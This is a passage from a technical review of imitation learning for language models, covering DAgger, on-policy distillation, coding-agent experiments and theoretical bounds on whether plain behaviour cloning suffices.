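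They first checked whether the teacher's continuations were good. Translating German into English by itself, a small network scored 28.6 on BLEU, while the teacher, a large network, scored 33.8. When the teacher completed translations that the small network had begun, the score was 31.4, so it made up roughly half of the difference.

Their method, ImitKD, replaces some of the fixed training texts with texts the student has just written, and the teacher supplies its preferred next word at every position. DAgger retrains on all the old data, which takes more compute each round, so Lin and colleagues instead use each small batch for one update. Students trained this way scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher than students trained without a teacher. They also scored higher than students that had cloned the teacher's texts.

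### On-policy distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues gave the method its current name in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). They noted that training on the learner's own behaviour was popular in robotics but rare in language-model distillation. The simplest current version has five steps.

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. The teacher receives the prompt and the student's response. In a single pass, it computes the probability it would have given each token, based on everything the student had written up to that point.
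3. Each token gets a score, log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).
4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

| Token in the student's response | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models expect it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
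| The teacher favours it more | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| The teacher favours it less | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |

The score, averaged over the student's own text, is the negative reverse KL. The teacher doesn't write anything, which saves a lot of computation because scoring a finished text is much faster than generating one.

Kevin Lu's *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines, October 2025) gives a real example. A trick question asks how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and the student treats it as arithmetic. The teacher assigns low probability to the tokens that begin each mistaken step in the reasoning. The wrong answer at the end gets no penalty, because it is predictable from that reasoning.

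Agarwal and colleagues' own method, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), is more flexible than these steps because it lets users choose how much of the training text comes from the student and how to measure the difference between the two models. They trained students of 77 million to 800 million parameters with a teacher of about 3 billion. When trained only on student-written text, the students improved 2.1 times as much on summarisation as with the usual distillation methods, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. The best measure of difference varied by task.

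*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a similar method at about the same time, using reverse KL over the whole response. Each token's score also includes the scores of all the tokens after it, so an early token that leads to low-scoring text gets a low score even if it looked harmless on its own. With this score alone, small students learned to repeat phrases, which the teacher rated highly. Some also produced empty responses, because most scores were negative and shorter responses therefore tended to have higher totals.

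Repetition probably scores well because a phrase that has already appeared three times is easy to predict a fourth time. Similarly, on Ross and Bagnell's cliff road, the expert was easiest to imitate after the car had gone over the edge. A teacher can assign a high probability to bad text, so a low reverse-KL score doesn't guarantee that the text is good. Thinking Machines nevertheless calls the score "unhackable", arguing that a low divergence always means the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability.

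Gu and colleagues dealt with the short responses by averaging the later scores instead of adding them. To counter repetition, they chose each token from a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student. DAgger's mixing parameter β does something similar when it gives the expert control for part of a drive.

### What it costs and who uses it

Thinking Machines started with an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 400,000 responses from a stronger model. The student solved 60% of the problems in AIME'24, a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% after about 150 updates, using 77,000 prompts. The company estimated that further fine-tuning on teacher-written responses would have required about 2 million prompts in total to reach the same score.

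That means on-policy distillation needs a ninth of the computing operations that fine-tuning does if the teacher's responses already exist, and about a thirtieth if someone has to generate them. Both ratios depend on the 2 million, which is extrapolated from the earlier part of the training curve, and nobody ran that fine-tuning. The comparison with reinforcement learning uses measured figures, reported by the developers of the Qwen3 models. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6% on the same test, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. The difference is plausible, since reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole response and a teacher gives one for every token. However, on-policy distillation needs a good teacher that already exists, and the 1,800 hours don't include making one.

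The teacher can also be an earlier copy of the student. Thinking Machines trained a chat model on internal company documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the score on the document questions rose to 41%.

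By mid-2026 several leading developers had adopted the method. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as examples. Most of these developers use it to combine models rather than to shrink one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes first training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming. A single student then writes responses in all these areas and learns from more than ten teachers, each covering its own field. The teachers in such systems are usually the same size as the student. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, caution that a student taught by several good specialists doesn't automatically keep all their strengths.

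### When it is DAgger and when it isn't

The common description of on-policy distillation as DAgger for language models is only partly right, though Thinking Machines does credit DAgger as an inspiration. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) separates two choices that usually go together: which model writes the text, and which KL divergence compares the models at each token.

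| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text | Supervised fine-tuning | A form of reinforcement learning from fixed data |
| Student writes the text | DAgger | Usual on-policy distillation |

With forward KL, the update at each point in a text is the same as in supervised fine-tuning on the tokens the teacher would write next. If the student wrote the text up to that point, this is DAgger's procedure. With reverse KL, the update is the same as in reinforcement learning. The student chooses each token, and the reward is the score in the table above, which is higher when the teacher gives that token a higher probability.

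The difference between forward and reverse KL matters most for actions the student would almost never take. Suppose the student has written "A man rides" and assigns a probability of one in a thousand to the correct next word, "a". Under forward KL, the teacher's preference for "a" immediately raises the probability the student gives it. When reverse KL scores only the tokens the student samples, "a" gets a score about once in a thousand attempts. In the other attempts, the student only learns that other words were bad. Song and Zheng explain that lowering one token's probability mostly raises the probabilities of other tokens the student already favours. *DeepSeek-V4* compares the teacher's and student's probabilities over the entire vocabulary, so that the update takes every alternative into account.

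When the student writes the text and the loss is forward KL, on-policy distillation therefore collects and labels data as DAgger does. GKD has a setting for this, and Lin and colleagues' method comes close when the student writes most of the text. But neither method keeps data from earlier batches, and Ross and colleagues' proof relies on training on all of it. Lin and colleagues argue that updating on one batch at a time has comparable guarantees, but those guarantees are for convex losses, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex.

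Zhao and colleagues tried all four combinations on mathematics problems, with teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters and a student of 0.6 billion. Letting the student write the text raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average, and by 3.55 points when training covered long responses of up to 4,096 tokens. This is roughly what one would expect from the robotics argument, because the student has more time in longer texts to drift from anything the teacher would write.

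Training with reverse KL made the student 2.45 points more accurate on average than training with forward KL, but it also made the student's answers much less varied. With long responses the variety nearly disappeared, and many answers ran on until they hit the length limit. The less varied students also did worse in further training. In one comparison on a standard set of mathematics problems, the reverse-KL student fell from about 45% to 36% during reinforcement learning, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to 45%. A developer who plans more training after distillation may therefore prefer forward KL, which is closer to DAgger, even though its scores are lower at first.

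Training on student-written text didn't always take less computing in this study. In a test with short responses, students trained on stored teacher text and probabilities reached 38–40% accuracy with substantially less computing than students trained on their own text. Thinking Machines measured its savings late in training, when each additional point from teacher-written text takes a lot of computing, whereas the student here was a base model that could still improve easily.

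### DAgger for coding agents

Agents resemble robots more than chatbots do, because their actions change things outside the text. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* describes a fairly faithful version of DAgger for models that repair software. Each decision is a whole turn, in which the agent reasons, issues a command and reads the computer's reply. Either the student or the teacher is picked at random to take each turn, and the teacher is picked less often in later rounds. The student trains on the teacher's answer in both cases.

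In a second version, the student does the first part of the task and the teacher finishes it. This handover is all the version takes from AggreVaTe, because it uses the same labels as the first version and doesn't measure how each action affects the result.

The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The students trained on tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems with automatic tests. The main evaluation used 466 problems from a separate benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The percentages below compare training methods on small models and don't show what the best coding agents can do.

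| Training | 4B student, problems solved | 8B student, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement came from plain copying, which added about 12 points for the smaller student and 16 for the larger one. The DAgger-style method added another 4.4 and 6.4. With 466 problems, chance can easily move a score by two points, so the small gaps between neighbouring methods could be noise. The DAgger-style method's advantage over supervised fine-tuning is more convincing because it appears at both sizes and also on 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, where the DAgger-style students solved 17% and 19% and the fine-tuned ones 15% and 12%. The comparison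 with reinforcement learning is weaker because the reinforcement-learning run used only 293 training tasks.

The team also measured covariate shift by having the 4B students work on 100 problems by themselves and calculating the reverse KL between student and teacher at every token. For the fine-tuned student, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to 0.126, while for the DAgger-style student it stayed near 0.10. This experiment compares what the student and teacher would do in the states the student reaches, whereas Lauffer and colleagues compared histories. The late rise is consistent with the fine-tuned student reaching unfamiliar states, but ordinary overfitting could also cause it. Measuring the same divergence on the teacher's own histories would help distinguish these explanations.

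Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted the 4B students' failures by their main cause.

| | Original model | Fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | DAgger-style | AggreVaTe-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with no repair submitted | 47.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| **Share of failed submissions** | | | | | |
| Wrong solution | 74.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.4% | 66.4% |
| Wrong file | 21.1% | 23.8% | 19.1% | 19.7% | 15.7% |
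| Code that doesn't run | 6.6% | 20.3% | 17.6% | 15.9% | 17.9% |
| **Share of runs with no submission** | | | | | |
| Repetitive loop | 16.0% | 30.5% | 44.3% | 22.7% | 23.7% |
| History too long for the model | 29.4% | 55.1% | 15.4% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Ran out of turns | 49.2% | 13.9% | 40.3% | 19.3% | 16.2% |

The original model often failed to submit anything, and every imitation method fixed this. The DAgger-style student solved about 20 more problems than the fine-tuned one. It edited the wrong file on about 18 fewer problems and submitted broken code on about 19 fewer, but it submitted about 18 more repairs that ran without solving the problem. It seems to have improved more at finding the right file and writing working code than at finding the correct fix.

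This table isn't good evidence that on-policy distillation makes agents repeat themselves. The 44.3% for repetitive loops is a share of the runs that ended without a submission, and the student trained with on-policy distillation had only about seven of those. Roughly three were loops, about the same number as for the fine-tuned student. Gu and colleagues' results are better evidence of the danger of repetition.

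### Letting the expert take over partway

Lauffer and colleagues had already tried a simpler arrangement in December 2025, which they call *on-policy expert corrections*. The student begins a programming task, and at some point a stronger model takes over and continues from the student's work. The trainers keep the attempts that pass the tests and use them for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The data can therefore include examples of how to recover from a long, failed search for a bug. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that an agent needs both this data and complete demonstrations by the expert.

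This arrangement needs only the expert's text. The tests also filter out cases where the expert made things worse, a check that DAgger doesn't apply to its labels. But they filter out the student's worst mistakes too, because an attempt that even the expert couldn't rescue never enters the data. Each attempt contains only one handover from student to expert, after which more and more of the history is the expert's own. Turn-by-turn mixing can put the student back in control and also collect the expert's response to the student's next mistake.

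In the experiment with 4B and 8B students, the version with a single handover beat fine-tuning by 1.6 and 3.9 points respectively, which were smaller gains than turn-by-turn mixing produced. That version trained on the teacher's labels for every turn, including the turns the student took, so it isn't an exact test of Lauffer and colleagues' method.

### Where the correction breaks down

A student that is too weak produces little worth correcting. Agarwal and colleagues begin with supervised fine-tuning because their method assumes that the student can already write adequate responses. In the coding experiment, the 4B student trained with on-policy distillation solved 13% of a 100-problem test set after about 3,000 training samples, against 20% for both methods that let the teacher act. A small student often ruins a task within a few turns, and the teacher then spends the rest of the attempt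 commenting on work that can no longer succeed. Behaviour cloning therefore remains the usual first stage before correction.

Generating new text throughout training takes a lot of compute, particularly for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found in *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* that the training signal is stronger near the start of a response. Thinking Machines also trains on partial responses, which is possible because the teacher can score a token before the model reaches its final answer.

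DAgger needs an expert that can give the right action in any state the student reaches, and a teacher model can't always do this. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics, a fixed teacher can continue a student's text to a correct answer less often as the text gets longer. In another experiment they describe, a teacher given more of a student's faulty reasoning came to favor the student's wrong answer over the right one. A few bad turns by a pupil don't change a driving instructor's idea of where the road is, but a language model continues whatever text it receives, so its advice can get worse in the states where the student needs it most.

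Some developers try to improve the teacher. One method that Song and Zheng cover trains the teacher to recover from text written by the current student, and another prepares it once, using text written by the untrained student. A third tests the teacher on each prompt and switches to reinforcement learning where the teacher isn't reliable. These checks work best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

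On-policy distillation also needs the teacher's probabilities for every token the student generates, and many commercial models return only text. Comparing the two models' probabilities gets complicated if they divide text into tokens differently. The DAgger-style method avoids both problems because it needs only the teacher's written action. Other methods train a separate model to distinguish the student's responses from the teacher's, or derive a marking scheme from the differences between them. These methods can work with text alone, but they evaluate the student's whole response and don't identify which word was wrong.

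The method also applies outside language. Song and Zheng write its loss for any state and action, as long as the student and teacher assign probabilities to the same choices. Robot policies built on pretrained vision and language models can meet this condition, so on-policy distillation could also train robots, the machines for which roboticists developed DAgger. But a robot would have to make its mistakes before a teacher could score them, and outside a simulator this takes time and can break things.

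## The case that plain copying is enough

In the coding-agent experiment, plain copying gave the students most of their improvement, and correction added a few points more. Foster and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect copying to do well. They accept that one mistake can ruin the rest of an episode, but attribute the T² in the worst-case bound to how earlier work measured errors. If errors are measured by the share of episodes with any mistake, a cloned policy's losses need not grow with the horizon, and no interactive method can beat cloning on every problem.

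Their results use rewards instead of costs. The learner's *regret* is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. Let R be the highest possible total reward in an episode, n the number of demonstrations (each a complete episode of T steps), and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from.

### Where the extra factor of T comes from

The older argument first bounds a cloned policy's error rate per step on the expert's states at about log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. It then applies the T²ε bound. If an episode can lose at most R, the regret is at most about RT log|Π|/n, which grows with T² when every step can earn a reward of up to 1.

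The older bound's estimate of the error rate is as tight as it can be when errors are clustered, and its estimate of the harm they do is as tight as it can be when they are scattered. Suppose there are 1,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each, and the policy gets one step in a thousand wrong. If its errors are clustered, it may get all 100 steps wrong in one episode out of 1,000 and fail only that episode. If it makes a single fatal error in each bad episode, it fails one episode in ten. But a policy that fails that often would almost certainly have contradicted some of the 1,000 demonstrations, so training wouldn't have selected it.

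Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example, in which the loss reaches the full T²ε, has a similar gap. It assumes a learner with a given error rate and leaves open whether training would produce one. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that cloning a single demonstration of that task gives a policy with no regret.

### Log loss over whole episodes

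The probability of a recorded episode under policy π is a product:

P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

The factors written with P describe the world, such as how a car responds to the steering wheel, and are the same for every policy. The logarithm of the product is therefore a constant plus Σ log π(a | s), which is the cloning loss with its sign reversed. Minimizing the log loss thus maximizes the probability of the recorded episodes, so cloning with log loss is maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over entire episodes, even though the loss has one term per step.

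Standard results on maximum likelihood then limit how far the learner's distribution over episodes can be from the expert's. They measure this with the squared *Hellinger distance*. For every possible episode, take the square root of its probability under each of the two policies, subtract one from the other and square the difference, then add up the results:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

The total is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no episode in common. The KL divergence, by contrast, is infinite when the learner gives zero probability to something the expert does.

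D² is easy to interpret for a *deterministic* expert, which always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose the world is also predictable, so the expert always produces the same episode, and the learner produces that episode with probability 0.99. Then D² = (1 − √0.99)² + 0.01, or about 0.010, which is almost exactly the probability that the learner departs from the expert somewhere in the episode.

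If the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

T doesn't appear in this formula. Foster and colleagues get from it to regret as follows.

1. Let one of the two policies act while the other names the action it would have taken at each step. Let ρ be the probability that they disagree at least once in the episode.
2. If they never disagree, the learner earns what the expert earns. If they do, the learner loses at most R. The regret is therefore at most Rρ.
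3. It doesn't matter which of the two is acting. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same states, so ρ is the same either way.
4. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most 4D².

Together these give

regret ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The proof deals with covariate shift in line 3. The expert's recordings are enough to estimate how often the learner will make at least one mistake when it acts alone. There is no need to estimate what happens after the first mistake, because line 2 already counts the whole reward as lost. The bound therefore assumes as much damage from a mistake as the older bound did, and it doesn't require the expert to be able to recover from one.

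When training goes perfectly, the choice of loss matters less than the analysis. If all the available policies are deterministic and one of them fits every demonstration, counting errors gives the same kind of bound. Foster and colleagues consider log loss more robust when training falls short of the best possible fit. A shortfall of ε can add RTε to the regret if the loss counts errors, but only about Rε if it is log loss. However, they average the errors over the steps of an episode and sum the log loss, so the two shortfalls are in different units. Language-model developers usually report log loss per token. An excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens, which makes the guarantee worthless even for a reward of 0 or 1. The horizon drops out of the bound only if the learner's total error over a response stays small.

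### A correct answer after 100 tokens or 10,000

Suppose a teacher model solves mathematics problems and always writes its most probable token, which makes it deterministic. A solution earns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so R = 1 however long the solution is. Let the student choose among a million policies, train it on 10,000 of the teacher's solutions, and set δ to 0.01. The bound is then

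8 × log(200,000,000) / 10,000 ≈ 0.015.

The student's chance of a correct answer is at most 1.5 percentage points below the teacher's, whether solutions are 100 or 10,000 tokens long. The older bound has an extra factor of T, the solution length in tokens, so it gives no guarantee even at 100 tokens.

The bound can stay the same as solutions get longer because n counts solutions, not tokens. Ten thousand solutions contain a million tokens if each is 100 tokens long, and 100 million if each is 10,000 tokens long. A student with a fixed error rate per token would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in 10,000 tokens, but the longer solutions give it a hundred times as many examples of the same policy, so its error rate per token can fall accordingly. A developer limited to a million tokens would have only 100 of the long solutions, and the bound would again grow in proportion to their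 length.

A real model can represent far more than a million policies. With 8 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, log|Π| is about 89 billion, and the bound wouldn't fall below 1 until there were more than 700 billion demonstrations. The bound shows how regret changes with length, but we can't use it to predict how well a particular model will do.

Foster and colleagues conclude that when a language model's errors build up, the cause may be a poor fit to the expert's distribution, due to the architecture, data or optimisation. They see no fundamental limit in next-token prediction itself of the kind some researchers have suspected.

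### What the bound requires

The total reward has to stay bounded as episodes get longer. A right-or-wrong score for the final answer meets this condition, but a driving score that adds a point for every second in the lane doesn't. With the driving score, R = T and regret can grow in proportion to T. That is still no worse than DAgger's guarantee for tasks with easy recovery, and cloning doesn't need easy recovery to achieve it.

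The learner's model class must also contain a policy identical to the expert's, an assumption called *realizability*. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, calls this assumption strong in practice, and unreasonable when a neural network learns from human annotators.

Finally, log|Π| must not grow with the horizon. In a task with 1,000 states and four actions, there are 4^1,000 ways to assign an action to each state, so log|Π| is about 1,386. If the learner has a separate rule for each of 100 steps, log|Π| is about 139,000, because what it learns about a state at step 3 doesn't help it with the same state at step 4. Ross and Bagnell's forward training has this drawback. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, applies the same parameters at every position in the text, and nearly all imitation learning in practice also shares parameters across steps.

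| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R log\|Π\| / n | RT log\|Π₁\| / n |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | T log\|Π\| / n | T² log\|Π₁\| / n |

The entries omit constants, and |Π₁| is the number of policies available for a single step. The quadratic penalty remains in only one of the four cases.

### Why interaction can't do better on every problem

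Foster and colleagues construct a very small problem to prove that interaction brings no general improvement. Each episode starts in an ordinary state or, with probability 1/(56n), in a rare one, and stays there for all T steps. The two possible experts act identically in the ordinary state and differently in the rare one. The learner earns reward only in the rare state, where it gets 1 for each step on which it matches the expert's action.

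With n = 100, the rare state has a 98% chance of never coming up during training, and the learner then has to guess. Being able to question the expert doesn't help, because the learner can't reach the only state where the answer would be useful. Any method therefore has an expected regret of at least a constant times T/n for at least one of the two experts. A wrong action loses only one point, so recovery is about as easy as it can be, and the result holds even where DAgger's guarantee is strongest.

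Interaction does improve the guarantee for learners with a separate policy for each step. For these learners, a log-loss version of DAgger has a bound of roughly u log|Π|/n, where u, as before, limits how much harm a single wrong action can do. The bound for cloning has R in place of u, and R can be much larger. When the steps share parameters, the bound for DAgger becomes uT log|Π|/n, which is no better than the bound for cloning unless u is far below 1.

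Rajaraman and colleagues had already studied tasks with few enough states to list, using a separate rule for each step. They found that the regret of cloning is at most on the order of |S|T²/n, where |S| is the number of states. No method can improve on this in the worst case, even if it can query the expert throughout n episodes. In a state that never came up in training, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where each action leads. Cloning's regret can therefore grow with T² in these tasks, and so can DAgger's unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

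Knowing which states actions lead to does help. Rajaraman and colleagues designed a method that copies the expert in every state the recordings cover and uses a model of the world to choose a policy for the other states. For a deterministic expert, this lowers the bound to |S|T^1.5/n, a tenfold reduction at 100 steps. A good simulator could therefore help more than an expert who is available to answer queries.

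### Experts who vary their choices

Language models usually sample their tokens at random, so a teacher may solve the same problem differently each time. For such a *stochastic* expert, the regret of cloning is at most about

√(σ² log|Π| / n) + R log(n) log|Π| / n,

leaving out constants and δ. The variance σ² measures how much the expert's random choices change its own prospects. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds R². For a right-or-wrong answer the horizon therefore still doesn't appear.

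However, the first term shrinks more slowly as data accumulate. Going from 10,000 demonstrations to a million divides the deterministic bound by 100 but this term by only 10. One observation is enough to see what a deterministic expert does in a given state, whereas it takes thousands to tell whether an expert goes left 50% or 51% of the time.

If every step can earn a reward, σ² can be as large as T², and the number of demonstrations needed to learn a useful policy can grow in proportion to T². Foster and colleagues prove that interactive methods can't avoid this in general. If no single action changes the expert's expected future reward by much, for better or worse, the number grows only in proportion to T. Recoverability, which earlier work used to explain the benefit of interaction, therefore also helps plain copying.

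### Experiments with longer horizons

Foster and colleagues tested cloning on four tasks. In each, the expert was a neural network and the learner was a network of the same design with random starting parameters, which guaranteed realizability. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at every horizon.

| Task | What the learner has to do | Regret at longer horizons |
|---|---|---|
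| Walker2d | Make a simulated figure walk by controlling its joints | About the same |
| Beamrider | Play an Atari shooting game from the screen image | Slightly lower |
| Car | Change lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal | Slightly higher |
| Dyck | Complete a string of brackets so that all close in the right order | Higher |

In Walker2d and Beamrider, the horizon ranged from 50 to 500 steps. The results fit the theory well, because longer episodes in these tasks require more of the same behaviour without making the expert's policy more complicated. Foster and colleagues suspect that performance on Beamrider improved because longer episodes contain more examples to learn from.

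The bracket task is the only one of the four that involves text. The expert and the learner were small six-layer GPT-2 models, and the learner scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With three kinds of bracket, "([()]){}" is valid and "([)]" isn't. Regret rose with completion length, although total reward was bounded and the model used the same parameters at every position.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to a harder expert policy, since a model that closes longer strings has to track more open brackets. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert's weight matrices and took the logarithm. This figure rose with length, but much less for the car task, where regret grew only mildly. The explanation is plausible and consistent with the theory, but the evidence is indirect because no test changed the length while keeping the difficulty of the brackets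 fixed. Long answers in real use are probably also harder to write than short ones, so even if the theory is right, a developer may well see cloning get worse with length.

The experiments give little support to the idea that plain copying works because of log loss itself. On Walker2d and the car task, training on squared error worked about as well as training on log loss. On Walker2d, though, log loss on held-out recordings predicted the learner's reward well. Under squared error, some policies with nearly the same held-out loss earned quite different rewards.

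### Where interaction can still win

The theorem is about the worst case across all problems, so interaction can still help a great deal on a particular problem. Foster and colleagues construct three examples of this.

In one example, a task has two steps. The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a wrong first action can be corrected in a simple way in the second step. Cloning has to learn the pattern, and it needs more demonstrations the more complex the pattern is. DAgger can skip the pattern and learn the correction in a few episodes. Its advantage comes from the correction being easier to represent than the behaviour it replaces, not from a long horizon.

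In another example, the learner receives the value of each action, as in AggreVaTe. It can then succeed in a few episodes on a task where cloning and DAgger both need many. Adding the same values to the expert's recordings doesn't help, because the learner needs action values for the states it reaches itself.

The last example adds to the two-expert problem a state that reveals which expert is the real one. The expert never goes there, so the recordings don't include it, and nothing in DAgger directs the learner to it. A learner that goes there on purpose can identify the expert almost at once. Foster and colleagues call this construction and the two-step one somewhat contrived, but they expect interaction to have practical benefits that vary with the problem.

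The comparison also depends on what one counts. The theorem counts whole demonstrations, so labelling one state counts the same as labelling a thousand. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each labelled state instead, and proves that a version of DAgger that asks for one label per round can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. The two-expert problem suggests why. One label in the rare state reveals everything about the expert, so the other T − 1 labels in a demonstration add nothing. In simulated robot-control tasks, interactive learning and a mixture of interaction and demonstrations both consistently outperformed cloning, provided that an interactive label cost only modestly more than a recorded one. Counting labels suits a human expert who charges by the hour, but it matters less when a teacher model can write a full solution cheaply.

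Earlier successes of DAgger don't contradict the theorem either. Foster and colleagues note that those experiments usually didn't test whether cloning would have done better with a different loss. Ross and colleagues, for instance, used a hinge loss in 2011. But a better loss probably wouldn't have kept the kart on the track. More demonstrations brought no improvement, and the kart's linear steering rule is unlikely to have matched a person's steering exactly. The coding students probably couldn't match their much larger teacher exactly either. The theorem's main assumption, that the learner can match its teacher exactly, is therefore doubtful in both cases, and in both cases correction helped.

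## The case that interaction helps because students and teachers are imperfect

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 accept Foster and colleagues' bound and study cases it doesn't cover. A student may be unable to match its teacher, and a teacher can make mistakes that the student shouldn't copy. Interaction may help in both situations, even when errors don't compound.

### Students that can't represent the teacher

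When no policy open to the student matches the teacher, the student can at best get as close as its limits allow. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how far training with log loss falls short of that. They use the squared Hellinger distance D² between complete responses and look for the smallest factor C for which

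D²(trained student, teacher) ≤ C × D²(best possible student, teacher) + a term that vanishes with enough data.

If the student can match the teacher, the distance on the right is zero, so C doesn't matter. Otherwise, C grows roughly in proportion to the length of the response, and more data doesn't help.

Suppose, for example, that a teacher always gives the same answer to the same prompt, every answer is 100 tokens long, and the student must choose between two policies. The first policy copies the teacher perfectly except on one prompt in a thousand, where it assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of the teacher's tokens. The second assigns a probability of 0.998 to every token the teacher writes.

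| | Average log loss per answer | Answers that differ from the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with a blind spot | 0.23 | 0.1% |
| Policy that is slightly unsure everywhere | 0.20 | 18% |

Log loss favours the second policy, although that policy departs from the teacher 180 times as often. With 1,000-token answers, both losses are ten times as large, so log loss still favours the second policy, but that policy departs from the teacher in 86% of answers and the first still does so in only 0.1%. Log loss penalises the first policy for every token of an answer it can't write, even though one wrong token is enough to make the answer wrong.

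A different loss for each token wouldn't fully solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for methods that fit the policy one step at a time, C must grow at least in proportion to length in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The theorem also covers some interactive methods, including Ross and Bagnell's forward training. But this growth matters little in the example behind the proof, where the best possible student has a D² of only 2^−H for H steps. At 100 steps, multiplying that by 100 still leaves a negligible number. The example also gives each step its own parameters, whereas a transformer shares them across steps.

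The expert's recordings contain enough information to avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an offline method that compares each candidate policy with every rival on complete responses. Its score for a response always lies between −1 and 1, however improbable the response is, so a rare blind spot can't outweigh good performance everywhere else. This keeps C constant at any length, but the method is impractical because it needs one large search nested inside another. For a simplified kind of language model, they also show that no fast offline algorithm can do dramatically better than next-token training, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is hard. They don't settle whether interaction with the expert would help, so their results are a reason to worry about plain copying with a weak student, but only indirectly a reason to prefer correction.

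### A gap at horizon 1

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, object that distance from the teacher can greatly overstate the harm, because a student can write a longer answer than its teacher and still be correct. They compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its answers, on problems from the AIME mathematics competitions. The two models were 30 points apart by response length alone, on a scale where 100 means no overlap, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points.

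Their own explanation starts from the reward and doesn't involve length. They treat a complete response as a single action, so the horizon is 1 and errors can't compound. Suppose a teacher solves a kind of problem with a short, clever argument 99% of the time and with a long, plodding one 1% of the time. The student can't produce the clever argument, but it can produce the plodding one or a similar one that is wrong.

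In supervised fine-tuning, 99 of every 100 demonstrations don't help the student choose between its two options. Interaction lets the student write one of the options and get the probability the teacher assigns to it. That probability is either 1% or zero, so a single query is enough to choose.

The theorem expresses the difficulty as a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability that the best possible student gives to a response and the probability that the teacher gives to it. In the example this is 1/0.01 = 100. For some problems, every offline method falls short of the best possible student by at least a constant times

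min{1, coverage × log|Π| / n},

where n again counts demonstrations and |Π| counts policies. A coefficient of 100 therefore means 100 times as much data. When the student can match the teacher, the coefficient is 1 and the extra cost disappears.

DAgger wouldn't help in this example. At horizon 1 the only state is the prompt, which doesn't depend on the student, so querying the teacher for a response only yields another demonstration. The advantage of interaction here comes from having the teacher score the student's own response, as on-policy distillation does.

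The teacher's scores are useful only if, among the responses the student can produce, high scores go with high rewards. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a student that picks points on a plane and earns a reward for any point in the upper half. The teacher's points scatter around a spot two units left of the centre and two units up. A student that can aim only along the vertical line through the centre matches the teacher's height and earns the reward 98% of the time. Another student can aim only along the diagonal from lower left to upper right, so moving up also takes it to the right, away from the teacher. Its closest match is the centre, where it earns the reward half the time.

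More generally, they split the teacher's score into α times the reward plus everything else the teacher prefers, such as brevity. If the student's average score is within ε of the best it could achieve, its reward is within (ε + δ)/α of the best possible student's. Here δ is the most such a student could gain in score by satisfying the teacher's other preferences instead of earning reward.

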